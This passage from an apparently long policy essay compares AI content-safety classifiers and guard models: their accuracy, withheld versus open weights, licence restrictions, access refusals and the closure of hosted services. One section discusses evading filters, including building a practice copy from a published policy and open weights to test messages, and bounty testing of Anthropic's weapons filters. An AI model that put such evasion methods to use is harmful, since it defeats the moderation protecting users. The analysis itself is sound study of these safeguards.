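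Developers don't give a traditional classifier the policy it enforces. As OpenAI explains, they label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. Anyone who wants to turn a published policy into such a classifier has to collect and label examples, then train a model. The labeled data and the weights are therefore harder to obtain than the policy, and a developer who withholds both keeps most of what someone would need to copy the classifier.

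Training can make a large difference to accuracy. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the AI company Reflection trained to recognize 14 kinds of harm, using about 60,000 labeled records and another 107,000 that a larger model had scored. On user requests, the classifier reached an F1 of 88.8 percent, against 76.5 percent for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which received the same policy as a prompt. Reflection wrote both the policy and the test, which probably favored its own classifier. The gap was smaller, between five and six points, on four public sets of requests from which the researchers had removed items whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy.

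Reflection released the classifier's weights under Apache 2.0, but a ministry that wanted to use them to censor its critics would have to label its own examples and retrain the model. The classifier does not take a written policy as input, and none of its 14 categories covers criticism of officials.

That work is getting easier, because language models can now do much of the labeling. Ovalle and colleagues had a panel of models label their records, and the panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88 percent of requests and 83 percent of chatbot responses. A published method can also save others from inventing one. About 18 months after Anthropic's paper, Astroware AI and an Indian university released an open-weight filter based on the same idea. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how they expanded the constitution to 2,940 subcategories and used it to generate most of their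 roughly 1.26 million training and test records in 46 languages.

HaloGuard's smaller version, with 0.8 billion weights, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public test sets, the best of any open guard model in the comparison. This shows that a small company could build a competitive filter from a published method and a general model that anyone can download. It leaves open whether outsiders can match Anthropic's withheld classifiers, because the developers did not test HaloGuard against them, and it checks only what users type, while Anthropic also checks the model's answers.

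### When the operator supplies the rules

gpt-oss-safeguard takes its rules at the time of use, so anyone can download the weights and combine them with a published policy or one of their own. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't limit whose rules the model may apply. ROOST worked with OpenAI on the release, and its announcement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, calls this design "bring your own policy" and describes the model as a resource "that can never be withdrawn". That permanence is as useful to a censor as it is reassuring to a small forum that depends on the model.

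OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the model's accuracy on policies it receives this way. In an internal test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. It also measured F1 on a moderation dataset it published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to an open-source chatbot.

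| Model | Public weights | Correct under every policy | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | No | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | No | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A score of 46.3 percent looks poor, but the test is strict. Suppose it used five policies and the model's errors were independent. A model that was right 86 percent of the time on each policy would then be right on all five only 0.86⁵ = 47 percent of the time. (OpenAI does not say how many policies it used.)

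The table also gives a rough idea of what OpenAI protects by withholding Safety Reasoner. It scores about six points higher than the larger open model on the internal test and two points higher on ToxicChat, and the two are nearly tied on the 2022 dataset. In the deterrence test, withholding the weights makes C, the cost of getting around the restriction, very high, because a ministry would have to steal or rebuild the model. But V, the model's advantage over the best substitute, is small if these scores are a good guide to the ministry's own task.

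The open model did less well in an independent test. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke. The easiest policies contained about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote the policies using invented concepts. The researchers also gave the models one rule at a time, after sorting out which exceptions and conditions applied to it. The table below shows how often each model found exactly the right set of broken rules.

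| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| With invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The conversations broke about six rules on average, so these scores are also much lower than they would be for a choice between "allowed" and "forbidden". Still, the drop from 38.6 to 2.0 percent means gpt-oss-safeguard can't be trusted to apply a long policy full of exceptions in one reading. Checking each rule separately helps a lot, but a policy with 29 rules then takes 29 runs, and somebody has to organize the exceptions first.

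This weakness may be a bigger problem for careful moderators than for censors. A newspaper that forbids insults needs exceptions for quotations, satire and reports about abuse, but a ministry that wants to remove every complaint about Mayor Ruiz can do without exceptions if it doesn't mind deleting some harmless posts. Zhang and colleagues did not test political censorship, but their results suggest that the free model works best with blunt rules.

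A free model can beat a classifier whose weights its developer withholds. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares how often safety filters catch harmful chatbot answers. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught more of them than OpenAI's hosted moderation model in nine of 11 categories. For privacy violations, it caught 94 percent, compared with 46 percent for the hosted model. These figures cover only harmful answers, so a filter that also flagged many harmless ones could still score well.

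Bluesky is a similar case. Majumdar and colleagues gave Google's downloadable Gemma 4 the published rules of Bluesky and its supplier, Hive. Gemma far outscored Bluesky's own system, which had an F1 of 0.22 on random posts. Bluesky's system caught 12 percent of the harmful posts and flagged no harmless ones, whereas more than half of Gemma's flags were wrong. Bluesky may have chosen to miss more harmful posts to delete fewer harmless ones. But anyone willing to accept more mistaken flags could use Gemma with the published rules and would gain little from Hive's withheld weights.

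Other developers have built guard models that follow supplied rules, so withdrawing gpt-oss-safeguard, even if that were possible, would not have prevented this use. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from China's National University of Defense Technology, trained from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports tests of another compact model on custom policies.

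### Scrutiny and evasion

Publishing a policy lets outsiders object to it, as they can to Ant Group's category for politically sensitive content. The policy is less useful as evidence of what a classifier actually does. Outsiders who can neither download the classifier nor send it text have to trust the developer's tests.

The nuclear classifier shows how little those tests may reveal. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries in a test and flagged no harmless ones. Anthropic also reports an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. If all the errors were missed weapons queries, then weapons queries made up about 0.038 ÷ 0.052 = 73 percent of the test, so only about a quarter of the few hundred artificial prompts were harmless. In real conversations, the classifier did flag harmless ones, including some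 about news from the Middle East. Anthropic disclosed these false alarms, but outsiders can't measure how often they happen.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the nuclear list than for most policies, because a person seeking help with a weapon could use the list to avoid the words and subjects that raise suspicion. Ordinary moderation has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a forum announces that it deletes posts with more than three links, spammers will post three. It could instead announce only that it deletes spam, but honest users would then have to guess the limit.

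A published description doesn't necessarily make a filter easy to beat. Anthropic told outside testers how an early version of its weapons filters worked and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got past them reliably. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, nobody had obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But that version was so strict that it refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic. Sharma and colleagues mention telling the testers about the system's architecture but don't mention sharing its constitution, the written rules behind the filters, so the result is weak evidence about the danger of publishing those rules.

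Policy-following models add another risk. A fraud ring could combine a company's published policy with open weights to make a rough practice copy of its filter. Majumdar and colleagues found that different models usually gave a post the same label when given the same policy. Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had an agreement score of 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they agreed more on the other posts. Nobody had written those posts to fool the models, so a practice copy might be less reliable for a fraud ring testing messages meant to get past the filter. The ring would still have to send some messages through the real filter, where the company could notice them.

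Developers can also share standards without releasing the tool that applies them. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI tests, published the hazard categories for its AILuminate safety test. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the companies being tested had no access to the model that graded their answers, which made it harder for them to tailor their models to the grader. Zhang and colleagues later adapted ten of their policy subjects from AILuminate, for a different purpose and with different models.

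### What a small developer can do with a policy

A small forum can give a published policy to volunteer moderators and use no AI. It can also supply the policy to a downloaded model. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, so the forum may not need a data center. A developer without suitable hardware can pay for a hosted model. Majumdar and colleagues spent up to $49 to run Google's Gemini on 4,000 Bluesky posts, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that price, a forum with 1,000 posts a day would pay about $12 daily.

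The details in a policy can matter as much as its main categories. In the Bluesky tests, adding specific rules and exceptions to the label definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. Large platforms publish many such details. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 26,000 words in Meta's policy and 3,000 in the Bluesky version they used.

A developer can also have software draft a policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tests a system that expands a short description of a category into an organized set of rules. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the expanded policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792. Switching to a Qwen model of similar size without expanding the policies raised F1 more, to 0.810.

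OpenAI encourages developers to translate its teen policies, but a translation may not work as well as the original. OpenAI's multilingual test of gpt-oss-safeguard measured accuracy on exam questions in a chat, not on classifying posts. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller model answered 81.9 percent of the questions correctly in Spanish and 52.6 percent in Yoruba. A Nigerian forum would therefore need to label at least a few hundred of its own posts to find out how often the filter was wrong.

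## What the restrictions cost developers abroad

A Nigerian forum that wants to filter posts in Yoruba needs a model it can download, retrain and keep using. Restrictions meant to stop censors and criminals can hinder each of these steps. The model's developer may refuse the forum's application for access or never answer it. The license may be unclear about what the forum can do, and a hosted service may close after the forum has come to depend on it. If the forum can't alter the model, it may have to accept a filter that works badly in Yoruba. License terms and the closure of one major hosted classifier are well documented, but refusals are known mainly from complaints on web forums.

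### Refusals at Meta's gates

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a student in France wrote that Meta had rejected every request for Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The student had paid for online courses whose exercises required the models. The rejection came in under 30 seconds, so the student concluded that no human had read the request, and asked what the criteria were and how to appeal. Another user suggested looking for copies elsewhere on Hugging Face, but the student had already switched to one of Alibaba's Qwen models and continued the course.

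In nimhar's thread *Access was rejected, in official llama website access was granted*, a Czech user who works as an expert witness complained of the same problem and explained how to convert the files from Meta's site into the format Hugging Face uses. For someone able to do that, the refusal added a little work.

In July and August 2026, three applicants in China appealed on Hugging Face for access to another Meta model, SAM 3, or its update, SAM 3.1, which outline objects in images. Cymbidiumssp, who listed Wuhan University as an employer, planned to find waste dumps and construction sites in satellite pictures (*Request to reset rejected SAM 3 access application*). CUDDLIU, who worked for a Shanghai robotics company, wanted robots to recognize stairs and obstacles (*Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*). hallowheart was doing academic research on robot manipulation at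 the Harbin Institute of Technology (*Request for reconsideration of gated model access*). Cymbidiumssp and hallowheart promised to follow the license, and Cymbidiumssp and CUDDLIU said they would not use the model for military purposes or surveillance.

These cases are only indirect evidence about guard models, because SAM is not a safety tool and the French student wanted general Llama models. They are also self-reported, and people whom Meta approves have no reason to post. Without approval rates by country, the complaints can't show whether Meta treats some countries more harshly than others. To use invented numbers, if Meta refused 1 percent of 10,000 French applicants and 50 percent of 200 Czech ones, each country would have 100 refused applicants and the number of complaints might be similar, even though a Czech applicant would be 50 times as likely to be refused.

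Some refusals may also be justified. The US government put the Harbin Institute of Technology on a trade blacklist in 2020 over its work for China's army, so an American company has reason to be wary of applicants from there. Software that finds construction sites in satellite pictures could also find new military bases. Meta can't tell from a form which of these applicants are telling the truth, so refusing doubtful cases will shut out some honest people.

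### Waiting and legal doubt

The French student lost little time because another model was good enough for the course. A delay does more harm when a company has already built a product around a model and needs its next version. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* sets no deadline for Meta to answer developers who ask whether it will allow their plans.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have particular reason to check whether a use is allowed, because Meta forbids using Llama to operate that infrastructure. Germany registers some companies, such as large water suppliers, as operators of critical infrastructure. Meta says registration doesn't stop a company from using Llama for other work. A German water company could therefore put Llama Guard in front of a chatbot that answers questions about bills. It probably couldn't put the same filter in front of an assistant that advises the people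 running the pumps, even though the filter might make that assistant safer. It's less clear whether the company could use the filter with a chatbot that takes reports of burst pipes and sends out repair crews.

Under Meta's license, a California court would hear any dispute with the company, although European users make their contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary. The company's risk may be small, given the doubts about enforcing such licenses. But it would have to pay a lawyer to find out, and a three-person firm in Lagos may not be able to afford one. A permissive license avoids most of this expense.

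### The European Union exclusion

For developers in the European Union, the terms on multimodal Llama models are clearer and much harsher. Meta's policy for Llama 4 withholds the right to use its multimodal models from individuals who live in the EU as well as from companies based there. It makes an exception for end users of products that contain the models. Meta has explained how the rule applies in several cases:

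| Who wants to use the model | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A company based in the EU | No |
| An EU resident working on a personal project | No |
| An EU resident working for a company based elsewhere | Yes, for that company's work |
| A foreign subsidiary of an EU company | Yes, but the EU company may not take part |
| An EU customer of a finished product | Yes, as an end user |

The exclusion therefore restricts European developers but hardly affects European users. A Berlin newspaper can buy a moderation service that an American company built on a multimodal Llama model, and the American company's engineers in Berlin can work on it, but a Berlin startup can't use the same model to build a competing service.

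When Meta announced in 2024 that it would hold back multimodal models from the EU, it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The exclusion wasn't meant to prevent misuse, but it still shows how a restriction by location affects law-abiding developers. Durner reports in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face's pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. A European developer could get around the block with a VPN but still wouldn't have a license, so a careful company would have to give up the model.

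The exclusion very probably applies to Llama Guard 4, although Meta doesn't mention it in the filter's main documentation. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the filter as natively multimodal, and NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* lists it under the Llama 4 license. That license defines "Llama 4" to include the language models, trained weights and software that Meta distributes on its download page. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* also explicitly applies the exclusion to an earlier filter that could read images. This weakens an objection that a European company could raise, that the definition begins with "foundational" language models and a filter isn't one.

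Losing that earlier filter may have hurt European developers more than losing Llama Guard 4 does now. In 2024, Meta believed the earlier filter was the first safety classifier for chatbots that interpret images. In Meta's own test, it wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of harmless chatbot replies, compared with 24.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. EU developers had few comparable tools then but have several now, and Llama Guard 4 did poorly on Bluesky's posts. Meta recommends Llama Guard 4 as a direct replacement for Llama Guard 3 even for text alone, but a European company can keep using the eight-billion-weight version of Llama Guard 3. That version reads only text and comes from Llama 3.1, whose terms don't include the exclusion.

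Meta has since relaxed its position on newer models. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records that Meta renamed its hosted service in July 2026 and dropped the service's ban on European developers using multimodal models. The new terms also left out the old language on retraining, so it isn't clear whether customers can still adapt a hosted model. A month later, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as its first open-weight release in 16 months and its first under Apache 2.0. Muse Glimmer can read images, and its license makes no exception for Europe, so a Berlin startup could retrain it as a filter, though the startup would have to do the safety training that Meta had already done for Llama Guard 4.

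### Derived tools and local languages

Meta's terms can also bind a developer who gets nothing directly from Meta. NVIDIA made a guard model by retraining the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, and its *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* lists both NVIDIA's license and Meta's. The model covers 23 categories of harmful content and nine languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Mandarin, which Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support.

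NVIDIA changed very little of the model to achieve this. It kept Meta's weights fixed and trained small additions to two grids of weights in each of the model's 32 layers. One grid measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the other 4,096 by 1,024. The method represents the change to each grid as the product of two narrow grids, in this case eight weights wide, so NVIDIA trained

32 × [8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (4,096 + 1,024)] ≈ 3.4 million weights.

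Meta supplied all but about 0.04 percent of the finished model's 8.03 billion parameters, which is why Meta's terms still apply.

Suppose a company in Bangkok retrains NVIDIA's filter on Thai forum posts and gives the result away. The company has to check two licenses, pass on Meta's restrictions, display "Built with Llama" and start the new model's name with "Llama". The European exclusion doesn't apply, because NVIDIA started from Llama 3.1. If NVIDIA had started from a multimodal version of Llama 3.2, the exclusion would presumably apply to its filter too, since NVIDIA can't give European developers rights that Meta withheld.

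The naming rule can apply even to a model that contains none of Meta's weights. According to Meta, a developer who uses Llama 3.1 or a later version to write training examples must put "Llama" at the start of the resulting model's name when distributing it. This matters for languages with few labeled posts, where a developer may want a language model to write training examples. A Kenyan group could use Llama to write examples in Swahili, train an unrelated model on them and still have to start that model's name with "Llama" when distributing it. Adding the name is easy, but developers have to know about the rule and keep track of where their examples came from.

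Meta explicitly allows developers to retrain Llama for languages it doesn't support. License terms are therefore a smaller obstacle to building a local filter than losing access to the weights. The Taiwanese telecom researchers, for example, could improve Llama Guard 3 because they had its weights. A customer of a hosted classifier with fixed categories could have changed only the threshold for blocking a post.

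Developers working in small languages have the most to lose. Neither Llama Guard 3 nor NVIDIA's filter officially supports Czech. Meta says that text given to Llama Guard 4 should be in English and that developers are responsible for testing other languages. A Czech company would therefore want to retrain Llama Guard 4 before using it, but the European exclusion prevents this. Translated training data may not adequately replace local posts. NVIDIA trained its filter partly on translations from English, and the filter's results on five test sets ranged from 67.0 to 95.4. The sets differ in difficulty as well as language, so translation alone can't explain the gap, but the gap is a good reason to test the filter on local posts before using it.

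It is difficult to estimate how much adaptation the restrictions have prevented, because a refused applicant may post a complaint, but a company that reads the terms and drops its plan, for example for a Czech filter, leaves no record.

### Dependence on a hosted service

Customers can lose a hosted service even if nobody has misused it. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for insults, threats and other kinds of abuse. The vendor profile *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)* lists 18 languages and more than 1,000 partners. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as the last day of service. Jigsaw planned to stop handling requests for access or higher limits in February, and it offers no direct help with switching to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen.

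That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't help a forum that depends on Perspective. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread for users of the Discourse forum software, one operator wrote that they had no other tool for detecting abuse and had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate for their community. Other users recommended a newer version of Gemini, which would probably work better but would leave the forum dependent on Google.

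Changing tools also takes work. A newspaper that hides comments scoring above 0.8 on Perspective can't assume that 0.8 means the same thing on another classifier. Suppose it publishes in four languages and labels 500 comments in each to choose a new threshold. At 30 seconds per comment, that would take about 17 hours. (These numbers are invented.) A newspaper could manage this easily, but it might be a serious burden for a volunteer forum. If Jigsaw had published the weights, both could have kept the old model running while they looked for a better one.

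Governments can interrupt a service too, as the Commerce Department did with its June 2026 order against Anthropic. The administration has since reversed the order, but the damage to trust may last. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that the order had "unnerved" executives, who warned that it could undercut a US program to promote American AI abroad. A foreign company deciding where to run its filter now has to consider whether the American government, as well as the supplier, might interrupt the service.

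### Guard models with fewer conditions

Many developers who can't get one of Meta's filters, or don't want its terms, can choose a different filter. Three of the five models below have a permissive license. The entry for IBM's Granite Guardian covers versions released up to 2025.

| Guard model | Developer | License | Languages | Reads images | Accepts the operator's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
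| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 license | Mainly English | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's and Llama 3.1's | 9 | No | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | 119 | No | No, fixed categories |
| SingGuard | Ant Group | Apache 2.0 | Several | Yes | Yes |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | Apache 2.0 | Mainly English | No | Yes |

Qwen3Guard is the obvious first choice for a Czech forum that checks only text. A European company that can't use Llama Guard 4 on images could use SingGuard instead. But an operator that keeps a foreign filter's default settings may also adopt its developer's politics. inclusionAI's *SingGuard-8b-GGUF*, a page for compressed versions of the filter, lists "political advocacy" and "unrest" under the default category for politically sensitive content. A forum that kept the defaults might delete an announcement of a lawful demonstration. The operator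 can replace the whole list with its own rules, though it would be wise to test whether the filter still treats political posts differently.

A ministry can replace the list just as easily. In the deterrence test, V is a restricted tool's advantage over the best substitute, and an honest developer also loses that advantage when Meta refuses access. If Llama Guard is worth $1,000 a year more than SingGuard to both a forum and a ministry, a refusal costs either one $1,000 a year. Better free filters shrink that advantage, so they reduce both the harm from mistaken refusals and the effect of refusals on censors.

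The two losses aren't always equal, because some honest developers can't use every substitute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated why American companies use Chinese open-weight models and found that they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as capable as the best American ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor used them for work such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These were general models, but the same advantages would attract a company looking for a guard model.

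The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An American contractor under such a ban would have to choose among filters like Granite Guardian, while a foreign censor could still use Qwen3Guard. Suppose the best filter open to the contractor is worth $6,000 a year less to it than Llama Guard, and the best one open to the censor is worth only $1,000 less. If Meta refused both, the contractor would lose six times as much as the censor. (These numbers are invented too.)

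Chinese developers or their government could also make substitutes harder to get. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The Washington think tank CNAS, introducing its analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, described draft Chinese export controls as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. TechRepublic warns in *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* that new rules could reduce access for foreign businesses. Such rules could not take back copies of Qwen3Guard or SingGuard already downloaded, but a forum might not get later versions that recognize new slang.

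### Sovereignty, activists and the case for exclusion

Many governments outside the United States and China want AI that a foreign supplier can't withdraw, and they often use open weights to get it. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of such efforts, counts 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and four did both, so 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on weights that someone else released.

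NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, similarly argues that open weights keep companies from becoming locked into one provider. The Brussels think tank CFG warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models would replace one European dependence with another. The warning is fair for future versions and for defaults such as SingGuard's. But customers would still be less dependent than with a hosted service, because they can keep running and altering the version they have.

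National independence doesn't necessarily protect citizens. A ministry that builds a filter on open weights doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, including any that might object to censorship. Activists want open models to protect themselves from their own governments. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions and a government can ask for them. A model on her own computer avoids that. Gladstein adds that hosted models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people.

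Meta refused applicants access to its models, although some of them could have found copies elsewhere. Those refusals count against Gladstein's claim that no one can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal assistants activists need. Guard models need less computing power, so an exiled newspaper could use one on an ordinary computer to remove threats against its writers without showing readers' messages to anyone else.

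People who favor more restrictions reply that a developer loses control of a model after releasing its weights, which even the industry letter accepts. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that the risks grow as open models become more capable and that governments have largely failed to address them. On this view, a few mistaken refusals are acceptable if they keep a dangerous tool from someone who would use it to hurt many people.

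A recent case in South Korea lends some support to that argument. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, which cites public reports, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026. The attacker used a DeepSeek model and an open-source Chinese tool for testing network defenses. The tool isn't an AI safety tool in the usual sense, but its developers faced the same choice about release, and its misuse seriously harmed people who had never agreed to take the risk.

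The argument is weaker for guard models. A filter that labels posts can't hack a bank, and a censor who is refused one filter can download another for free. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers rigorously assess a model's risks to decide how open it should be. This makes sense for a model that can write cyberattacks, because testers can measure that ability before release, but testing a guard model can't show what its next user will do with it.
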